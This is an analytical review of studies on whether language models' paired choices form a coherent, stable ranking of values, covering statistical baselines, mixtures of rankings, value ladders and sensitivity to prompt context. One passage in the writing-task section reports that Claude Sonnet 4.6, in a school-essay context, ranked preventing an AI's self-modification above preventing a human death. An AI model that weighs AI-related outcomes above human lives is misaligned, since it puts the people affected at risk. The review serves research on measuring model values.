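The easy pairs in a varied list raise accuracy, just as they lower the cycle rate. A hypothetical chooser can show how much they raise it. She sorts the 500 outcomes into piles of equal size, from worst to best. She always prefers the outcome from the better pile, and tosses a coin when both come from the same pile.

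| Number of piles | Highest accuracy that utilities could reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 10 | 95% |

With only two piles, good and bad, the accuracy is 75%. Six piles are enough to match GPT-4o, even though the chooser has no preference among the 83 or so outcomes in each pile. An accuracy of 92% is therefore compatible with a very coarse ranking, although GPT-4o probably doesn't choose like this, and its errors may be spread more evenly.

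The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.1 and the teaching scenarios. Autenrieth wrote three versions of each of 48 educational principles: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. About two thirds of all pairs combine different kinds of version. A chooser who always preferred following to neutral and neutral to contradicting, and otherwise tossed a coin, would be predictable in about 84% of pairs. The observed figure is 92.8%, so GPT-5.1 does make finer distinctions, but far fewer than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

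Accuracy also discards the probabilities. Suppose the fit predicts 0.55 for two pairs, and the model picks the predicted winner in 20 of 20 trials for one pair and 9 of 20 for the other. The first prediction counts as correct and the second as wrong, although the second was much closer to the observed rate. The log-likelihood is about 12 lower than a perfect prediction would give for the first pair, but only 0.4 lower for the second. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between the Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models, which can produce nearly the same ranking while predicting different probabilities.

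### A better baseline

Random answers are too weak a baseline, because almost any sensible response to the content of the outcomes will beat them. A more informative test would compare the fitted utilities with a crude sorting into good, neutral and bad outcomes, or with people's ratings of how desirable each outcome sounds.

Another option is to predict a model's choices from a different model's utilities. If utilities fitted to Llama 3.1 405B predicted 88% of GPT-4o's choices, only four of the 92 percentage points would reflect anything particular to GPT-4o. This would not be surprising, since large models are similar. The claim of coherence would still hold, but the choices would more likely reflect a shared sense of what is desirable than values specific to one model.

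A fit's accuracy should be judged against the highest possible score as well as the lowest. Researchers could estimate the highest by splitting each pair's twenty trials into two halves, balanced for order, and checking how often the majority choices in the two halves match. An accuracy of 92% would be excellent if the halves agreed on 93% of pairs, but less impressive if they agreed on 99%.

Accuracy should also be reported by how far apart two outcomes are in the fitted ranking, since choices between close neighbours are the hardest to predict. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* takes a similar approach to cycles, drawing its groups of three from outcomes that are consecutive in the ranking. It also refits the utilities to 1,000 resampled sets of items, which shows how much its results depend on the particular list.

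*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) offers a formal test of whether choice probabilities fit a model with one score per item, such as Bradley–Terry. The test simulates choices from models that satisfy this assumption and measures how poor the fit can be by chance. If real data fit worse than nearly all of the simulations, one score per item is not enough. The paper's simulations cover 15 to 55 items with 12 or 20 comparisons per pair, which is close to the size of the studies with 50 outcomes. A failed test wouldn't show which model describes the choices better, but researchers can compare the single scale with specific alternatives, such as the mixture of several rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose.

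## Are the remaining inconsistencies noise around one ranking?

A Thurstonian fit treats contradictions in a language model's answers as noise. It assumes that each outcome has one place in a single ranking, and that random variation around those places sometimes leads the model to choose the lower-ranked outcome. Chawla and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a model's choices come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that the choices are less coherent than a good fit suggests, because improving an outcome can make a model less likely to choose it.

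### A test for more than noise

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared 50 jokes, 50 US cities by population, 50 radioactive isotopes by half-life, and 50 pedestrians from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should hit. The questions about cities and isotopes have correct answers, so a well-informed model should answer them consistently.

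The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers order three items by average win rate. The choice between the top and bottom items should be at least as decisive as each of the other two choices. If those two have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 and the top item beats the bottom one with a probability of only 0.6, the shortfall is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The researchers average the shortfall over all 19,600 triads, counting zero where there is none, to get one number for each model and task.

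Some shortfall will appear by chance in any finite sample, so the researchers need a baseline. They construct it in four steps:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the choice probability from the difference between two win rates. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls and equals one half at a difference of zero.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from this curve, with as many comparisons per pair as in the real data.
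4. Compare the real average shortfall with the simulated ones.

The real shortfall was larger than the baseline in nearly every case. Pooling four wordings and two presentation orders might have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. Every result was still significant at the 5% level, and most p-values were the lowest that 1,000 simulations allow. They conclude that "no single preference utility, however noisy" can explain the inconsistencies.

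The size of the effect varies widely. With wording and order fixed, OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall on the Moral Machine was 9.2 percentage points above the baseline, while Qwen 3.6 35B's on city populations was only 0.02 points above it. An excess as small as 0.02 points may mean very little, because the baseline is approximate. It assumes that the difference in win rates determines the choice probability, which is not exactly true even for a Bradley–Terry chooser.

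### How several rankings produce a cycle

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how majority votes on each pair of options can produce a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. The same thing happens with the earlier chooser, who draws one of three rankings of the kayak, the parrot and the umbrella before each answer. Each preference in the cycle appears in two of the three rankings, so the chooser expresses it with probability 2/3.

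A ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows in a cycle, so the three choice probabilities add up to at most 2, whichever rankings the chooser draws from and however often it uses each one. If the three probabilities are equal, each is at most 2/3. Noise lowers this limit. If the chooser follows the drawn ranking in 90% of choices and picks the opposite option in the rest, the limit falls to 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.63.

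Psychologists use this limit to distinguish variable preferences from intransitive ones. For example, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to choices among five items, with each pair presented fifteen times.

Chawla and colleagues turn the idea into a statistical model. Before each answer, the language model draws component k with probability π(k). Each component is a Bradley–Terry model with its own scores and its own share of coin tosses α(k), so the choice probability is the average over components:

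p(x,y) = Σ π(k) · [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(−(s(x,k) − s(y,k)))) ],

where s(x,k) is the score of x in component k. The fit allows up to five components but favours using few. In tests on simulated data, it recovered up to four components well and was less accurate with five. It also failed when coin tosses dominated, or when there were many components with similar scores.

### How many rankings do the models need?

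Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)), where π(k) is the weight of component k, so that a component with a weight of 1% counts less than one with 50%. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. People's votes in the Moral Machine split into components of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57.

The next table shows the effective number for each model, followed in brackets by the excess shortfall in percentage points. A dagger marks a fit that did not converge properly.

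| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (7.8) | 4.08 (2.1) | 1.64† (2.4) | 2.99 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (2.6) | 1.99 (1.9) | 2.00 (1.2) | 2.18 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (8.6) | 1.00 (4.1) | 1.00 (2.8) | 1.00 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (3.3) | 1.00 (3.1) | 3.12 (1.1) | 1.00 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (9.2) | 1.00 (7.7) | 3.49† (5.8) | 4.86 (6.3) |
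| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† (3.9) | 4.48 (5.5) | 1.88 (3.8) | 3.03 (3.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (8.6) | 2.97† (not given) | 1.00 (1.7) | 1.11 (0.02) |

One ranking is enough in 8 of the 28 cases. In those eight, the shortfall still exceeds the baseline by 3.3 points on average, compared with 4.1 points in the other 20. OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives are among the eight, yet they have one of the largest excesses in the table. Something other than a mixture of rankings causes the violations in these eight cases, and it may well contribute to those in the other 20.

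At the other extreme, values of 4.5 or more are close to the cap of five. They could mean that the model uses many rankings, or that a mixture is the wrong description and the fit uses every available component to approximate something else.

Some of the components make sense as moral outlooks. The most common one among people spares children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals, while the 26% component spares doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the first (rank correlation 0.68). Neither of Gemma 3 12B's two components matches either of these human components. Fitting the human votes takes several rankings, as expected, because the votes come from many different people.

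On factual questions, the extra components look more like confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main component ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st, while two other components rank it third. Triads that include Denver violate strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the average triad. Inconsistency with this kind of structure evidently occurs in factual judgments as well as in values.

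### Does the mixture predict better?

Adding components never worsens a mixture's fit to the data, so Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture on pairs left out of the fitting. They divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. In most cases the mixture predicted choice probabilities at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, whether or not that model included coin tosses. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives.

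They estimate that five of the seven models have more than 1.6 effective rankings for jokes and that four have more than two for populations, but the extra rankings apparently do little to improve predictions in these tasks. These estimates don't support their claim that the mixture helps exactly where the data need several rankings, and that it helps little with jokes and populations because one ranking nearly suffices there.

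Some components may also correspond to different prompts. The researchers repeated their transitivity test for each wording and order, but they fitted the mixtures to answers pooled over all eight combinations. If a model ranks jokes one way when the prompt casts it as a professional comedian and another way when it doesn't, the pooled answers will look like a mixture even if the model uses a single ranking for each prompt.

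Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures when they analysed prompts separately. Thirteen of the 60 sets of moral choices fitted a mixture, including five each from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek and none from Gemini or Llama 4. Yet Gemini's choices did fit a mixture when averaged over all twelve of its sets, so pooling can make a mixture appear where no single set supports one. Chawla and colleagues' model can only produce probabilities that stay within the limit of 2 for every possible cycle, but they don't report whether the choices of the seven language models they tested do so.

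The result of such a check also depends on temperature. When a model answers immediately with one of two tokens, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. The three probabilities add up to 1.8, so a mixture of rankings could explain them. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability rises to 0.69 and the total to 2.08, so no mixture could. The model's scores for the two tokens in each comparison are the same at both temperatures.

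In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026), Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober tested 20 models at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, using gambles that tend to produce cyclic choices in people. They found substantial violations of transitivity in many models, whereas their 2025 study of ten Llama models had found hardly any. One likely reason is that the newer study read the choice probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. With sampled answers, a model could pass because its choices were too noisy to reveal a violation.

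### One ranking with unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues' conclusion about a single utility depends on the kind of noise they allow. They write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which is true if the noise has the same distribution for every item. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, says the same of the standard Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) also links the property to identically distributed noise, and contrasts it with dice that have different means and very different variances.

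But the model that Mazeika and colleagues fit gives each outcome its own variance, and it can violate strong transitivity with only one ranking. A list of 50 outcomes shows how this would affect Chawla and colleagues' measure. Suppose 49 outcomes have means spread evenly from −2 to 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the last outcome, x, has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 3. Let y and z be the outcomes with means close to 1 and 0. Then x, y and z win about 78%, 75% and 50% of their comparisons, and

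p(x,y) ≈ 0.69, p(y,z) ≈ 0.99, p(x,z) ≈ 0.80.

The widest choice falls short by 0.19, even though the majority choices all agree with one ranking. Only 6% of triads contain x, so x alone would raise the overall average by at most about one percentage point. Several outcomes like x could explain many of the smaller excesses in the table. An excess of eight or nine points would require very unequal variances throughout the list, which seems less likely but is possible.

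Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture of two rankings with a Thurstonian model that gives each item its own variance. All the models in their held-out test assume the same noise for every item within a component. The comparison would be fair because the models are similar in size. For 50 items, the Thurstonian model has 98 free parameters and the mixture has 101. The Thurstonian model might do well on the cities, where much of the inconsistency comes from a few items. It would give Denver a large variance without changing the rest of the ranking, while the mixture needs a second complete ranking to move one city.

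The two accounts also overlap more than they seem to. Each time a Thurstonian chooser draws utilities for all the outcomes, the draws rank those outcomes, so a Thurstonian model is itself a mixture of a huge number of rankings, most of them variations on the average one. Chawla and colleagues need to show that a model's answers cluster around a few distinct rankings. Their data can't show this directly, because each answer concerns a single pair and nothing records which answers came from the same ranking. They acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the distinct rankings and that correlated noise could produce the same pattern. They suggest looking for the rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

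A few violations can't be explained by unequal noise. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favours sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. This is a majority cycle, which no Thurstonian model can produce. The published results don't show how many violations are cycles and how many are only choices less decisive than they should be.

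### Value ladders

Ajayi and colleagues look for contradictions another way. They take an outcome from Mazeika and colleagues' list and write three worse and three better versions of it, making a "value ladder" with seven rungs. *Incoherent Values?*, the presentation by the researchers' laboratory, MINT, includes a ladder about happiness. The lowest rung is a faint flicker of contentment, the fourth is the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", and the highest is the most intense happiness the person has ever felt.

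If a model prefers rung 5 to rung 4, and rung 4 to some other outcome, it should also prefer rung 5 to that outcome. To test this, the researchers compare every rung with 30 fixed statements, such as "1 alligator is saved from death". They ask about each pair twenty times, ten in each order, at temperature 0. Each ladder has seven rungs, so comparing it with one statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and 100 ladders with 30 statements give 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes their main test, strict monotonicity, if it never falls from one rung to the next.

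They ran 16 configurations of 10 models, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two configurations and the two versions of Z.AI's GLM-4.5 as separate models. On average, 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. When asked to compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, however, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So most models can order the rungs as intended, but they don't apply that order consistently when the alternative is not on the ladder.

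The lowest score belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no training as an assistant. According to the appendix, its curves tend to slope the wrong way, so it usually became less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improved. This is hard to reconcile with its result on a trend test, where 87.4% of its curves were significant, because the paper describes that test as checking only for rising curves. The other 15 configurations range from 25.3% to 80.1% and average 62.8%.

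The curves that fail usually don't fail by much. The closest curve that only rises or only falls explained 93% of the variation on average. For random points, a rising curve would explain about 27%. For example, a curve with win rates of 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 1 fails the strict test, but a rising curve still explains 90% of its variation.

Held-out predictions support the same reading. The researchers predicted choices from the rung and the fixed statement. Trials in which the model chose the ladder outcome received a higher predicted probability than trials in which it didn't in 91.8% of comparisons, compared with 66.4% when the rungs were shuffled. The models clearly respond to how good an outcome is, even though single steps often go the wrong way.

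### How strict is the test?

A curve has six steps and fails if any one of them is reversed. If reversals were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean only about 8% of steps go the wrong way.

Sampling noise alone could cause many reversals. Suppose a model is undecided between a fixed statement and each of two neighbouring rungs, so that both true win rates are 0.5. With twenty independent trials for each rung, the two observed rates would be equal about 12.5% of the time. The higher rung would have the lower rate in half of the remaining cases, so a reversal would appear about 44% of the time. If all seven true rates were 0.5, fewer than one curve in 500 would pass.

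Temperature 0 changes this calculation, because most win rates should be 0, 0.5 or 1. It removes most of the sampling noise but magnifies small shifts in near-ties. If a small change in wording lowers the underlying probability of choosing an option from 0.51 to 0.49 in both orders, the observed win rate drops from 1 to 0.

Commercial services can still give different replies to the same prompt at temperature 0. Ajayi and colleagues describe a simulation that estimates whether chance could explain a failed curve, and a count of reversals too large to be chance. They report results for neither, so the share of failures that comes from noise is unknown.

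The test can also be too lenient, since a curve passes if it stays level. A fixed statement that beats every rung, or loses to every rung, produces a level curve. So does a model that always answers "A", because its win rate is exactly 0.5 at every rung. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate, but its average curves are unusually flat. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% had a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without clear evidence that the model was responding to the rungs.

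### Does reasoning make choices more coherent?

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more coherent, and that it increases coherence more than size does. They ran six of the models both with and without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed and the percentage with a significant trend.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
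|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

The large gains are all in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. Claude and Nvidia's Nemotron improved by a few points, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid's coherence fell by almost nine points. These results are much stronger evidence of a benefit for GPT-5.4 than of a general rule.

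The share of curves with a significant trend fell for all six models. A model that reasons may choose based on the two kinds of outcome, such as a person's feelings and an animal's life, and give less weight to how strong the feelings are. That would flatten its curves, and flat curves pass more easily. This can't be the whole explanation, because held-out predictions also improved for all six models.

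The reasoning runs also used a different prompt, which told the model to take its time before answering instead of asking for a single letter. In these runs, the GPT-5.4 models had an output limit of 150 to 200 tokens, and the other reasoning models had a limit of 3,000. The researchers dropped replies they couldn't parse, so if long deliberations hit the limit, the remaining answers may come disproportionately from easier questions.

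Size had no consistent effect within the GPT-5.4 family. Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the full model, with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%) and Mistral's 3-billion-parameter Ministral (58.2%) scored about as well as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This is evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' inference, from simpler tests, that coherence grows automatically with scale.

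But three models from one family can't establish much about a trend, and a small model may do better on the strict test partly because it is less sensitive. If it ignores fine differences between rungs, it will produce level curves, whereas a model that responds to every detail has more chances to fail. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, might make the small model more coherent.

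### Ladders written and checked by models

A reversal counts against a model only if the higher rung really is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers picked out 35 for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders in three ways:

- **Pairs.** GPT-5.5 had to prefer the higher rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons. 123 ladders passed.
- **Ranking.** It had to put all seven shuffled rungs in exactly the intended order. 109 ladders passed.
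- **Property.** It judged ten times whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine ladders passed outright, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive.

The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders, and 100 ladders remained after all three checks. At most nine of these have clear evidence that only one property changes.

In MINT's example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving the alligator, and the ladder's win rate fell at only two steps, from rung 3 to rung 4 and from rung 6 to rung 7. The wording of the rungs could explain both drops. Rung 4 is a plain statement of seven words, while its neighbours explain at length how the feeling compares with the person's usual moods. Rung 7, the highest, adds involuntary laughter or tears, which might sound alarming if they last ten minutes.

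Using models as writers and judges may also favour some of the models in the test. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and has the highest pass rate, although its flat curves could also explain that rate. The GPT-5.4 models come from the same company as the judge, and the full GPT-5.4 agrees best with the intended order. No people took the test, so we can't tell whether a score of 60% or 80% is low by human standards.

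The breakdown by subject is even weaker evidence. Ajayi and colleagues report that models are least coherent about religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But the result for religion comes from one ladder, the result for personal freedom from three, and the result for the most coherent category, life and species, from only four.

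### Reversals that noise cannot explain

Some of the failures remain when we use each model's own order instead of the intended one. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 picked the higher rung in every direct comparison, in both orders, for 70 of the 100 ladders. About 1,760 of its 3,000 curves failed. The other 30 ladders account for at most 900 of these failures, so at least 860, or 29% of all curves, come from the 70 ladders that GPT-5.4 ordered perfectly.

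If the model's replies repeat at temperature 0, each of these failures includes a cycle. The model chose a higher rung over a lower one, but in at least one presentation order it also chose the lower rung over the fixed statement and the statement over the higher rung. A single ranking can't produce this cycle, even if some comparisons are noisier than others. Adding a constant bias towards one position can't produce it either, because the ladder outcome has the same position in both comparisons with the statement.

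A mixture of rankings might still explain them. Any ranking that puts rung 4 above the alligator and rung 5 below it must also put rung 4 above rung 5. So the win rate against the alligator can fall from rung 4 to rung 5 by at most the share of choices in which the model prefers rung 4 to rung 5. If GPT-5.4 preferred rung 5 in 99% of trials at temperature 1, a mixture would allow a drop of at most one percentage point. At temperature 0, a 60% preference and a 99% preference produce the same choices, so we can't tell from Ajayi and colleagues' data whether a mixture explains the inconsistencies.

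A model may also weigh different features in different comparisons, as the car buyer did when she compared speed in one pair and safety in another. Chawla and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it. For example, a vivid description of happiness could draw attention to the person's feelings in one pair, while the alligator's death matters more in the next. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes a version of Bradley–Terry for such cases that gives each item two numbers instead of one. This version can represent strong cycles that neither a single ranking nor a mixture of rankings allows.

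The probabilities at temperature 1 for the three choices in each failed step would help distinguish these explanations. If all three are close to one half, the contradiction is real but small, and a single ranking remains a good approximation. If the probabilities around the cycle add up to more than 2, a mixture of rankings can't explain them either.

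## Does the ranking hold when the prompt or the task changes?

Most of the choices discussed so far came from one kind of question, in which a model sees two outcomes and names the one it prefers. People usually ask language models for something else, such as an essay or working code, and the model may have to choose between values as it writes. Utilities fitted to the two-outcome questions describe the model in general only if its ranking stays roughly the same in other settings.

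### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with five kinds of change to the prompt:

- seven languages (English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish)
- altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors
- different phrasings, such as asking which option the model would "select"
- different labels for the options, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2 in place of A and B
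- a long software task placed before the question, with a bug report, some code and the model's proposed fix

They fitted new utilities for each variant and calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of sets. The correlation is 1 when plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line, and about 0 when the sets are unrelated. The correlations were high for all five kinds of change and far above those for randomly generated utilities.

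This is good evidence that the overall ranking doesn't come from a habit tied to one letter, phrase or language. But random utilities are a weak baseline here, just as random answers are for held-out accuracy. A better baseline would be to fit utilities twice to answers from the same prompt, which would show how much of the remaining difference is noise.

For the software logs, the researchers also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes as they revealed the log in ten steps. For GPT-4o mini, the fitted slopes ranged from −0.06 to 0.07, which they describe as minimal drift. If those figures are per step, the largest adds up to about 0.6 over the whole log, on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3. A shift of that size could move an outcome past many nearby ones in a list of 500.

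### How a high correlation can hide a reshuffle

A correlation over a varied list depends mostly on the large differences in it. Suppose that two prompts produce these (invented) utilities:

| Outcome | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease is cured | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Malaria is eradicated | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Everyone gains access to clean water | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| You receive a kayak | 0.2 | −0.2 |
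| You receive a parrot | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| You receive a bicycle | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| A nuclear war breaks out | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Most species die out | −3.2 | −2.8 |

The second prompt reverses the order within all three groups, so a quarter of the 36 pairs have a different winner. The correlation between the columns is still 0.99, because the distances between good news, gifts and catastrophes are much larger than the distances within each group.

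Using ranks instead of utilities helps only a little when the list is long. If a ranking of 49 outcomes is split into seven consecutive blocks of seven, reversing the order within every block changes the direction of one pair in eight, but the rank correlation with the original is still 0.96.

A high correlation between the rankings from two prompts can't show that a model would make the same choice between two similar outcomes under both. Many of the more striking claims about models' values concern such pairs, such as a life in one country versus a life in another.

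### The same choice inside five writing tasks

The software log changes the context, but the model's choice is unrelated to the programming. Trhlik and colleagues made the choice part of the task, which they call the deployment context. They used five: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a vlog (a video diary), and a neutral version with only the question. They named the task in one line before the options, and in another line after them told the model to reason within that task and state its preference. They didn't assign the model a character, though the vlog script required it to write in the first person as the user.

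The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each made 126,000 choices between countries and almost as many between outcomes. Together they made more than 1.2 million choices.

The country experiment follows up an audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham, who concluded that ChatGPT consistently favours the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries. Trhlik's team asked about six traits of seven countries from the Global North and eight from the Global South. Four of the traits are matters of taste: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have more objective answers.

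The researchers tested whether each model's choices on each trait differed between each pair of contexts. Of the 300 tests, 37% were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This test may miss some changes because it adds up shifts over all 105 pairs of countries, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. A separate test of each country's rank, corrected for the number of tests, found a significant change between at least two contexts for 76.7% of country-trait combinations.

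Relative to their own averages, all five models favoured the Global South more in the vlog and the Global North more in the neutral version. An audit using only the neutral version would therefore make a model look more favourable to the North than it usually is. On matters of taste, the gap between the two groups' average ranks changed by 1.9 places out of 15 across contexts, compared with 0.4 places on the objective traits. Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the South overall on matters of taste.

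### Context, wording and temperature

Any change to a prompt could shift a few answers, so the researchers repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded instructions, and again at five lower temperatures.

| What changed | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording of the instructions | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

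The figure for temperature is what chance would produce. Rewording had a small effect, moving countries by 0.36 places on average. The effect of context remained after both changes. With the new wording, 31 of the 60 comparisons between contexts were significant, and at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, between 25 and 31 were.

This comparison is fair because the same tests on the same model detect a much larger effect for context than for wording. But it covers only one model and one alternative wording, and Trhlik and colleagues report no such comparison for the 50 outcomes. The evidence that context matters more than wording is therefore stronger for opinions about countries than for utilities.

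### What moved among the fifty outcomes

The 50 outcomes stayed in roughly the same order when the context changed. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96, and the average outcome moved by about 2.5 places, compared with about 17 if the rankings were unrelated. Saving lives still ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above debt.

But the correlation is also 0.96 in the example with seven reversed blocks, so we can't tell from this figure whether the ranking held among similar outcomes. The researchers therefore also calculated correlations within each category. In the table, the lowest correlation is between each model's two most dissimilar contexts, averaged over the five models.

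| Category | Average change in overall rank | Average correlation within the category | Lowest correlation within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Human life | 2.9 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| The model itself | 2.7 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| AI agency | 2.7 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Money | 2.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| World events | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The order within categories was clearly less stable than the order between them, but it mostly held. Even for human life, the average correlation was 0.88. The outcomes in that category are preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven world regions. Such similar outcomes probably have close utilities, so a small shift can reorder them. The correlations for outcomes about the model itself are also easily changed, because that category seems to contain only four outcomes, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four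 lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

Noise explains only part of this movement. After correction for multiple tests, an outcome's rank differed significantly in 21.9% of comparisons between two contexts, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings from Reddit posts differed most from the rest, with shifts 39% larger in comparisons that involved Reddit than in those that didn't. Rankings from the neutral version differed second most.

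The neutral version is the most similar to the prompts in earlier work, so it matters that its results aren't an average of those from the other versions. The models' written reasoning also differed in the neutral version, with the most hedged language of the five contexts and a formal, essay-like style. Models apparently assume a context of their own when the prompt doesn't give one.

Some of the shifts affect the choices that worry safety researchers. In the school essay, for six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in that region. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who used only the neutral question would not have seen this preference.

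Trhlik and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to context, because Claude had the largest number of statistically significant changes and Llama 8B the smallest. The size of the changes supports this less well, since Llama 8B's outcomes moved by 2.7 places on average and Claude's by 2.6. Only 12% of Llama 8B's changes were significant, compared with 33% of Claude's, probably because Llama 8B's choices are noisier, which makes the same movement harder to tell from chance. Llama 3.3 70B had the steadiest ranking of the five models, with an average change of 1.5 places.

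Exchange rates, which are ratios of fitted utilities with "no change" set to zero, changed more than ranks did. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was, on average over the models, 2.47 times the smallest. This factor ranged from 1.69 for Llama 8B to 3.68 for Claude. For exchange rates between large sums of money and human life, the factor was about 1.9.

These factors compare the two most extreme of five contexts. Between any two contexts, the typical factor was 1.55. Some of the variation must also be estimation error, because five fits within a single context would give slightly different rates too. For one in ten pairs of outcomes, the rate changed by a factor of 22 or more. Such extreme values are most likely when one of the two utilities is close to zero, because a small shift then changes the ratio greatly.

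### Changing the form of the answer

A small experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 varied the answer format rather than the job. The twelve options were "Do nothing", "Do anything you like", and ten tasks that Claude Opus 4 had strongly liked or disliked in Anthropic's tests, such as writing a short philosophical poem or designing a lethal virus. The models answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced them to pick an option. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the choices into ratings, with "Do nothing" set to zero.

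Each option's rating had the same sign in both models and both formats, so the same tasks were always rated better than doing nothing. How much better varied, sometimes substantially. Part of the difference arose because both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, which left little evidence about how those tasks compare. For some other tasks, the ratings differed by more than sampling error could explain, possibly because free text lets a model reason before it chooses.

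The models also chose between sequences of two tasks, which tested whether a sequence's rating equals the sum of its tasks' ratings. The ratings and sums were clearly correlated, but five of the twelve options were seriously harmful, so counting the harmful tasks in a sequence would predict much of its rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks.

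If ratings added up, a model that preferred each of two tasks to doing nothing would also prefer doing both to doing nothing, but a utility function doesn't require this. Someone may enjoy writing one poem but prefer a rest to writing two, and her preferences can still be complete and transitive. The result is evidence against adding up fitted utilities, but not against the existence of a ranking.

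### Who is asking?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's safety and behaviour, describes two relevant experiments. In the first, the model chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600, then carried out the one it chose. The standard prompt said the choice was entirely up to the model. The researchers compared the ranking from this prompt with rankings from five others.

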